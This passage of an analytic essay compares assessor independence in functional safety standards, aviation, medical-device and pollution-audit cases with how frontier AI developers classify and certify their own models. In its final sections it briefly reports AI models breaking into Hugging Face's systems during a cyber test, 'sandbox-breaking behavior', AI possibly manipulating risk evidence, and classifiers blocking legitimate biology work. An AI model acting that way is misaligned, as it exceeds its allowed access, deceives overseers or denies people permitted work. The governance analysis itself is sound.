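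Without a further rule, the supplier would now have two ASIL B parts, and the table would only advise a functional safety assessment. Under the standard, however, confirmation measures follow the ASIL of the safety goal and not that of the parts. As Omnex puts it, engineers can develop the element as ASIL B, but the confirmation measures "must be in accordance with" the D. The requirements for the braking system come out like this:

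| Task | Grade that applies |
|---|---|
| Designing and testing each controller | Methods for ASIL B |
| Reviewing the hazard analysis | I3, as for every item |
| Reviewing the safety analyses | I3, from ASIL D |
| Functional safety audit | I3, from ASIL D |
| Functional safety assessment | I3, from ASIL D |

The rule makes sense because a split between two controllers moves the risk as well as reducing the work. The danger then lies mostly in what the controllers share. The same engineer may have misread the specification for both, or the same compiler may have put the same error into both programs. A reviewer who sees only the main controller can't find such a fault. The safety analyses should reveal it, because they include a search for failures that could hit both controllers at once. An I3 reviewer of that analysis is checking the claim the split depends on, that the two controllers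 are sufficiently independent.

Under IEC 61508, dividing the pressure tank's risk reduction between two protections also lowered the independence required of the shutdown function's assessor, which is a gap in the standard. Under ISO 26262, a car company can decompose the braking system's safety requirements, but the assessor of the finished system must be as independent as before.

### Inside the company, with no certificate

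I3 requires assessors from a different department or organization, so a manufacturer can do everything in the table with its own staff. A central safety department with its own head, its own budget and no say in the brake project's release decision is enough for an ASIL D assessment. Some large companies can also meet IEC 61508's highest level internally, so in practice the two standards are fairly close at the top. They differ on new designs, because the ISO table has no counterpart to IEC's stricter entries for novelty, and a company's first steer-by-wire system needs the same I3 as its later ones.

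The car standard is also more lenient at the lowest integrity levels. IEC's draft calls for an independent person to assess even a SIL 1 function, but ISO 26262 does not require an assessment at ASIL A and only recommends one at ASIL B. It compensates by spreading independent review over many documents, so a second person sees the work long before the final assessment.

Neither standard requires outside certification. Carmakers expect it for most of the management standards they impose on suppliers, but Omnex stresses that ISO 26262 has no provision for it. ISO 26262 requires a safety case instead. Omnex concedes that safety cases are often subjective and says their purpose is to get the parties to accept a subjective position together. A certificate wouldn't remove the subjectivity, but it would mean that someone outside the company had accepted that position.

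### What contracts and type approval add

ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard, and most of the pressure to follow it comes from customers. Omnex names BMW, Mercedes, Volvo and the supplier Bosch as the first to push for it, followed by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, calls it the recognized standard for functional safety in the field. According to Omnex, Europeans also expect litigation to bring more companies into line, because a manufacturer in a liability case is held to the published state of the art. A company that had skipped the review of its hazard analysis would have a weak defense.

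Contracts can also bring in a more independent assessor than the table requires. When a supplier develops the brakes, both the supplier and the carmaker appoint a safety manager, and they agree who does which part of the work. If the carmaker sends its own assessor to the supplier, the assessor meets I3 because the carmaker is a separate organization. The carmaker also has more reason to look for faults than a paid outsider, since it would have to recall the cars if the brakes failed. But it has a launch date to meet, so late in a project both companies may want the assessment to pass.

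Type approval adds a narrow check by the state. In the European Union and many other markets, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation No. 79 on steering, for example, requires the manufacturer to explain the safety concept of its electronic steering control to a testing body designated by the authority. The testing body then provokes faults in the vehicle to see whether it reacts as described. The UN rules on braking have an annex with similar requirements. Outside testers therefore examine some of the systems whose failure would be most dangerous, but they don't set or confirm ASILs, and their tests don't replace the confirmation measures. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards.

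### The third edition

ISO is revising the whole series. HORIBA MIRA expected publication in the last quarter of 2027, and the American testing company UL Solutions also gave 2027 in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), with artificial intelligence among the topics. *Road vehicles*, a project listing from the German standards institute DIN, dates the start of work on Part 2, which contains the independence table, to October 2024. ISO's listing for the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers agreements between customers and suppliers, gives 14 October 2026 as the start of a twelve-week ballot. Neither listing mentions a change to the grades, so the 2018 definitions of I0 to I3 still stand.

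The move to centralized car designs may affect independence more than any new wording in the standard. ISO 26262 assumes an item with a clear boundary, such as braking or steering, but HORIBA MIRA points out that manufacturers are moving to designs in which a few computers run many functions. If the brake controller and its monitor become two programs on one computer, it is harder to show that they fail independently. Independence between departments is also harder to establish, because the department that runs the shared computer has a part in the brakes, the steering and the lights, and can no longer assess any of them from outside.

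## Evidence from aviation, medical devices and industrial audits

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 lack evidence on whether more independent assessors judge more reliably, but other fields provide some. In American aviation, a manufacturer's own employees do much of the assessment on the regulator's behalf. European makers of medical devices hire an outside company to do the assessment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed how outside auditors were chosen and paid, then measured whether the auditors reported more truthfully.

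### Airborne software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator, accepts it as a way to show that software meets the certification rules. Software gets a level from A to E according to what its failure could do to the aircraft. The level comes from a safety assessment of the whole system, which engineers do before they apply DO-178C. Each level has a list of objectives, and the developer must meet some of them "with independence". Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, gives these counts:

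| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Other published counts of the independent objectives are three lower at each level, with 30 at level A, 18 at B, 5 at C and 2 at D. On either count, the number of independent objectives rises much faster from level C to level A than the total number of objectives. At levels C and D, independence applies mainly to quality assurance, which checks that the developers followed their own plans. At level B, someone other than the developer must also check that the source code matches its design, and at level A, that the test procedures are correct.

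Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that when an objective requires independence, someone who did not produce the item must verify it. A colleague on the same team therefore qualifies, as at ISO's grade I1, and a software tool can sometimes replace the colleague. Quality assurance staff also need the authority to ensure that others correct the problems the staff find. But DO-178C doesn't require another department or company even at level A. As the level rises, it requires a second person for more checks, whereas IEC 61508 keeps one assessment and requires a more independent assessor.

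Setting a level too low also reduces the number of independent checks, much as the mining recommendations call for a weaker assessment at a low SIL. Any outside view has to come from the regulator.

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of that outside review to manufacturers. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, a company runs a unit of its own employees who check designs against FAA rules and make findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing calls these employees authorized representatives and pays their salaries. The case for delegation is practical, since these engineers know the design and the FAA could hardly employ enough specialists to review every part of an airliner.

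Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX brought the arrangement under scrutiny. Boeing had added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people on board.

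The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed inquiry into the certification. Over 18 months, the committee's staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and traced what Boeing's representatives knew and what reached the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
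| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Four representatives knew. | No evidence that any of them told the agency |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. | No evidence that the representative told the agency |
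| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. | The officials who, hours later, let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them. | The representative did not pass them on |

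The concerns raised in June 2016 match what later happened on both flights, so the people with delegated authority were competent enough to see the danger. They also had access to the design and test data. But their route to the independent agency was weak, and other Boeing employees could stop a concern before it reached the agency.

Boeing also misclassified the hazard, rating an unintended activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. Federal guidelines allow four seconds for such a response, far less than the test pilot needed. After the redesign, Boeing did not reevaluate the system or analyze how single or multiple failures would affect it. Neither Boeing nor the FAA gave MCAS the safety-critical designation that would have brought closer review. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the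 committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

The House staff worked for the committee's Democratic majority and used harsh language in their report, so corroboration matters. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* supports their main point. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. He also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House staff concede that a representative's silence didn't always break FAA rules. This makes the case more useful as evidence, because the procedures themselves allowed the regulator to remain uninformed.

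In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Without a comparable survey of government inspectors, it is impossible to say how much of this comes from being on Boeing's payroll. In a draft survey of the FAA's own safety organization, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason why employees don't report them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes a case in which FAA managers, despite working for a separate organization, sided with Boeing and overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for the 787.

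Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks for its delegated unit, and the act forbids supervisors to interfere with that employee's work for the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate the finding of compliance for critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

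Manufacturers' employees still do certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the manufacturers still control their pay. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit in a way that made retaliation against these employees harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations that the inspector general made in 2021, when he was not convinced that the agency's oversight structure could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit.

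### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

European law on medical devices goes further and requires an assessor from outside the manufacturer for devices above the lowest class. The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of class I devices, such as ordinary bandages and wheelchairs, declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. From class IIa upward, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company, which a national authority designates to assess devices and then supervises. Some class I products also need a notified body, but only for a specific aspect, such as sterility.

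The three higher classes of medical device all require the same independence from the assessor, but the assessment becomes more thorough as the class rises. For class IIa, the notified body examines the technical file of at least one representative device in each broad category. For most class IIb devices, it does so for each narrower group, and for class III it examines the file of every device. The manufacturer proposes the class, chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

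Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants under an earlier version of this scheme. From 2003, European law put breast implants in class III. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company that had no part in designing or making the implants and would easily count as an independent organization under IEC 61508.

For years, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency visited the factory and found the industrial silicone. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A court in Marseille convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

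TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of its purchase before the auditors came. In those years, TÜV Rheinland never ordered tests on finished implants or examined the company's business records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for its output.

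A German patient's lawsuit reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. It did have to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that it had.

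The PIP case does not prove that payment by the manufacturer caused the failure. TÜV Rheinland described itself as a victim of the fraud, and announcing visits was normal practice at the time, so a publicly funded notified body might have done the same. But a company that competes for clients has little reason to go beyond its legal duties if doing so annoys them. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* tested this market with an invented hip implant modeled on one that had failed in patients. They reported that at least one notified body was ready to approve it. Their test is better evidence about shopping for an assessor than the PIP case, though it involved only a few companies.

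The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the earlier law in 2021, mostly addresses how notified bodies work. They must now audit a manufacturer at least once a year and, at least once every five years, visit unannounced and test production samples. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. European and national experts jointly assess a notified body before its designation. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body.

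### A trial of auditors' incentives in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator that changed how auditors got their work, who paid them and how others checked them, but not the auditors themselves. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit from a certified private firm, which the plant hired and paid. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney gas, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

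The scheme already had many of the safeguards that reformers often ask for. Audit teams needed specified scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove its certificate for false reporting. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Given the low fees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

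The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked roughly half of them at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- **Payment:** a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
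- **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** from the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges belonged to a class of auditor that could never audit these plants, so they had no future business with them to protect. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the control plants, which had kept the old system. The auditors at those plants didn't know that anyone would repeat their readings.

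The falsification is clear in the dust readings. Auditors at control plants reported 93% of plants as under the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, but back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to attract attention.

| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Control plants | Plants in the new system |
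|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

At control plants, about 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limits, but auditors reported about 85%, so roughly 29 percentage points were false reports of compliance. The new system cut this by 23 points, or about 80%. Nearly a third of plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the reduction was still 19 points after correcting for this. Some false reporting remained under the new system, as the table shows.

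Some audit firms worked at both kinds of plant (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. Under the new system, the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. Their qualifications, equipment and organizational distance from the plants were identical in both settings, so these cannot explain the difference.

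Pollution also fell. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average concentrations at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. This is a substantial difference because plants vary so widely. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, even 0.13 standard deviations is about 27 milligrams per liter, and the legal limit is 30. The estimate is somewhat fragile because a few very dirty control plants contribute to it. Capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

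The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the cleanup happened at the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It ordered a closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half. More truthful audits therefore made a difference where the regulator was likely to act on them.

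The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks, while back-checks alone would still let audit firms benefit from a reputation for leniency when they want plants to hire them again. Accuracy pay began a year later, and reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants where it applied. This suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, though the timing of the change was not random.

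Two years may also be too short for auditors and plants to find ways around the new rules, for example by bribing the back-checkers. Pollution readings are easier to check than many safety judgments. A second person can repeat a reading ten days later, but no repeated measurement can show whether a hazard analysis is complete.

Duflo and colleagues believe that the underlying conflict exists wherever the audited party hires its auditor, and they knew of no market where it didn't. They cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between the agencies' ratings of the same companies was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the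 companies they audit.

### Thin evidence within functional safety

No well-known trial in functional safety has, like the Gujarat trial, given similar projects assessors with different degrees of independence and counted the faults each found. Such a trial would be difficult because dangerous failures are rare, projects differ greatly, and faults that every assessor missed may stay hidden for decades. Specification errors were behind almost half of past serious incidents, which is a reason for assessors to look for them, but it doesn't show whether an outside company would have found more of them than another department.

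An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 addressed a related question, whether people working separately make different mistakes. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without contact with one another, and Knight and Leveson ran a million test cases on each version. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

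The subjects were students who wrote programs rather than assessing them. But an assessor from another company who has the same training and textbooks as the designers may well overlook what they overlooked. In that case, IEC 61508's stricter independence requirements would add little for a novel design.

### Distance, money and the chance to look

The IEC and ISO scales mainly measure how separate an assessor is from the developer, and the Gujarat auditors were already separate from the companies they audited. A package of random assignment, central payment and back-checks changed their reports. The trial shows that separation is not enough when the audited company can replace an unwelcome auditor. It doesn't show whether separation helps, because it included no in-house auditors for comparison.

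TÜV Rheinland, PIP's assessor, did not make surprise visits or test the finished product. Little extra expertise was needed, since a competent chemist could have identified the wrong silicone in a sample, and the inspectors who found it did so by looking in the factory. Payment is a plausible reason why TÜV Rheinland did not look harder, but there is no direct evidence for it.

The 737 MAX case is the best evidence for keeping assessors at a distance from the developer, though it covers only one company and has no control group. Boeing's representatives had the competence and access to assess the system, but they were under pressure from their employer. The FAA had the distance and the power to refuse a certificate, but it lacked the information. Moving the assessment entirely into the agency would have removed the pressure, but it would also have taken the work away from the people who understood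 the system best. The 2020 act keeps the representatives and tries to protect their access to the FAA, which seems a sensible compromise if the FAA also reviews the most important assumptions itself.

This evidence doesn't settle how organizationally distant an assessor should be, but it suggests that a rule on independence should also specify who selects the assessor, who pays, what the assessor may inspect without warning, and who repeats some of the work. IEC's highest level of independence partly addresses payment, since it requires separate management and resources, but a client's fee can still be the assessor's main income. Judged only on organizational distance, TÜV Rheinland and the Gujarat auditors would both have reached that level.

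## How frontier developers set and certify their own tiers

PIP had to hire another company to certify its implants, but frontier developers mostly certify themselves, under frameworks they also write. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a British research center, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

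### Anthropic: two people decide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), current since 8 July, has four capability thresholds. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. The third covers AI systems with enough trust and access to sabotage important work. The fourth covers automated research, for now only on AI. None covers cyberattack, so the ability for which OpenAI rated Astra Critical has no tier in Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic still restricts what its models will do in cybersecurity.

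Anthropic's internal experts test its models and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors and whose trustees hold no stake in the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

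Neither decision-maker at Anthropic qualifies as an independent person, IEC's lowest level of independence. The officer proposes changes to the thresholds, oversees the safeguards and approves releases, and so is directly responsible for the work under assessment. The chief executive is also responsible for revenue and launch dates. The same two people therefore classify the model, assess its safeguards and release it.

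There are some internal checks on them. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, and any of them can object that the public version is misleading. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received it. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a board member receives complaints about the officer. The employees who read the report resemble independent persons in the IEC's sense, but they have no vote and all work for the company.

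The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists Claude's review of the sabotage assessment. A model may well be a useful critic, but IEC's definitions include no level for an assessor that is also the product. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

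Outside review becomes compulsory only at the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic decides when a model has crossed it. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Neither weapons threshold makes review compulsory, but the Trust can request a review of any report.

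The rules for choosing reviewers address some of the problems in Gujarat. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 the Trust must approve the choice. A reviewing organization can't hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on working with companies like Anthropic. The word "entirely" makes the second condition weak, and the policy has no rule on who pays the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but by then the chief executive and the officer have already made their decision. IEC 61508, by contrast, requires the assessment to finish before the hazard exists.

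Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is close to a functional safety audit, since it covers procedures and not whether the outcome is safe. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires the same independence for the audit and the assessment, whereas Anthropic keeps most of the assessment in-house.

### OpenAI: an advisory group and the leadership

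OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that classifies models and advises on safeguards. Leadership can reject the panel's advice, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI does not require that members had no part in building the model. Some members may meet IEC's definition of an independent person or department, but the framework doesn't guarantee it.

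OpenAI's safeguard requirements grow with the tier. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. But the same people judge whether the safeguards are adequate at both tiers, and outside testing remains at OpenAI's discretion.

OpenAI's process has become stricter since the summer. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. These staged reviews resemble IEC's phase-by-phase assessment and correct a weakness of frameworks that assess models only at release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, the kind of written argument that ISO 26262 requires. But according to the post, the determinations "may be reviewed"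 with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is unclear which reviews reach the group.

OpenAI also sets tiers in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its contents list cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no tiers for manipulation, and the contents of the *Frontier Governance Framework* have no separate entry for AI self-improvement. An outsider asking which tier a model is in may therefore need to specify the document.

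In December 2025, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced outside cyber defenders to advise and work with its teams, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The announcement did not give the council a say in how models are classified.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that the other three large developers published in 2025 followed the same basic arrangement. The third edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defined "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests designed to give notice before a model reaches one of these levels. A governance body inside Google then decides whether the safety case is good enough for release. For the levels on automated AI research, the review also applies before large-scale internal use.

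Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defined its tiers by outcome, based on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Meta committed not to release a High model until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a Critical one. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that helped an attacker no more than existing tools do would stay below these tiers, however dangerous those tools were.

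xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which set numerical limits. One was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those on biological and chemical weapons. Of all the frameworks, this comes closest to the failure probabilities that define a SIL, and an outsider with the same questions could check it. But the figure measures how well the safeguard refuses, not how dangerous the model would be without it, and xAI chose the questions and ran the test.

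None of the three tied a higher tier to a more independent assessor.

### The decisions on IEC's scale

The table shows how the two frameworks used to classify Astra and the Claude models handle the same decisions. The last column gives the rung that each framework's text guarantees, regardless of practice.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Guaranteed rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes and changes the thresholds? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves after consulting the Trust | Safety Advisory Group reviews, leadership approves | None |
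| Who runs the tests? | Internal experts, and outside parties "as appropriate" | Staff, and outside evaluators when OpenAI thinks it warranted | None |
| Who decides that a model has reached a tier? | Chief executive and officer | Safety Advisory Group | None |
| Who approves the safeguards? | Chief executive and officer | Leadership, on the group's advice | None |
| Who can overrule? | Board, whose approval (with the Trust's) is compulsory only for marginal-risk arguments | Board | None |
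| When is outside review compulsory? | For a heavily redacted report on a model past the automated-research threshold | Never | Organization at Anthropic, none at OpenAI |
| What is public? | Redacted Risk Report every three to six months, system cards on new models | System cards on new models | Not applicable |

A board is separate from the people who build a model, but it supervises managers and has no staff of its own to examine a hazard analysis, so it doesn't match any of the levels of independence in IEC 61508. The standard accepts in-house assessment even at SIL 4 if a separately managed and funded safety division does it. A developer could create such a division, but neither framework requires one.

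### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI already tended towards higher cyber classifications before Astra. Coulton (2025), in the Bloomberg Government brief *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI strengthened its protections without waiting for proof that a model was High.

In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The new results arrived over a few days, and OpenAI reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. The "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof, since the stricter controls start while the evidence is still incomplete. OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments with restricted network access and strengthened the encryption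 of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It also added monitors that read Astra's written reasoning and alert security staff when the model attempts something risky.

These controls are expensive and slow development. Constantin put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Astra was part of the reason, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test.

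On 1 September, after 25 days of further evidence and tests, OpenAI confirmed the tier. Its explanation matched the first of the framework's two routes to Critical, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The framework requires this to happen "without human intervention", while the announcement describes it as happening without a person guiding each step, which is slightly looser. The difference probably doesn't matter for Astra, but in a closer case OpenAI would decide how to interpret a definition it wrote.

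The designation went against OpenAI's commercial interest, at least in the short run. It made safeguards compulsory during development, slowed work on the model and gave critics a reason to oppose its release, although it also had some benefit as advertising for the model's capabilities. OpenAI released Astra two days later, because a Critical rating allows deployment if the company judges the safeguards sufficient. A developer can classify a model strictly but assess its safeguards leniently, and the Astra designation is evidence only of how strictly OpenAI classified the model.

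OpenAI has since held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it meets the company's safety standards. OpenAI made that decision itself too, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to release.

### Claude and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend on whom the model helps. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, do from start to finish what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

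Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organizations. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It reached the same two conclusions for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

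Anthropic loses business by accepting that its model has reached CB-1, so a company that cared only about sales would have little reason to reach that finding. Fable's classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, block most biology research tasks, including legitimate ones, and an older model answers instead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, which suggests that the earlier version turned away many requests.

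Finding that a model has not reached CB-2 brings no such burden. Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. At CB-2, Anthropic would have to extend those safeguards to more kinds of use and tell policymakers which routes to a weapon are most worrying. It recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security against theft at that level, but it doesn't commit to doing so alone.

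No test result marks the border between tiers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Claude on demanding biological and chemical problems. Graders estimated that submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible without Claude in the 16 hours available. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Claude exaggerated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

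Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on CB-2 but complained that no outsider knows how high the estimate would have had to be to change it. The estimate rose by nearly 80% between two models without moving either into a new tier. That may be right, since a model can save more working days without being able to replace a leading specialist. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, a failure probability of 1 in 100 is on the border of SIL 2 whoever calculates it.

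Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance, with fixed pass marks. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Anthropic made the change because preset tests may miss new risks or trigger too early, and because the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both are fair points about a young science, but the decision now rests on a judgment that others can dispute but cannot check by repeating a test.

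### Thresholds that move

Developers can also change the threshold itself. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2, saying it wanted to better track the threat it was concerned about. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected that the old text covered models that significantly help the relevant attackers in general, while the new one counts only models that can substitute for rare expertise. He called this a strictly harder threshold to pass, and noted that Anthropic described the change as a revision in the policy but as a clarification in a system card. The new wording may well describe the danger more accurately, but it is also more favorable to Anthropic.

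Anthropic had already changed a safeguard in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third level of security had to resist, eight days before it first applied that level to a model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, points out that the company could always revise its commitments, but adds that readers easily got the impression that it was binding itself. By contrast, ISO's committees revise their tables over years, and carmakers can't edit them between two car models.

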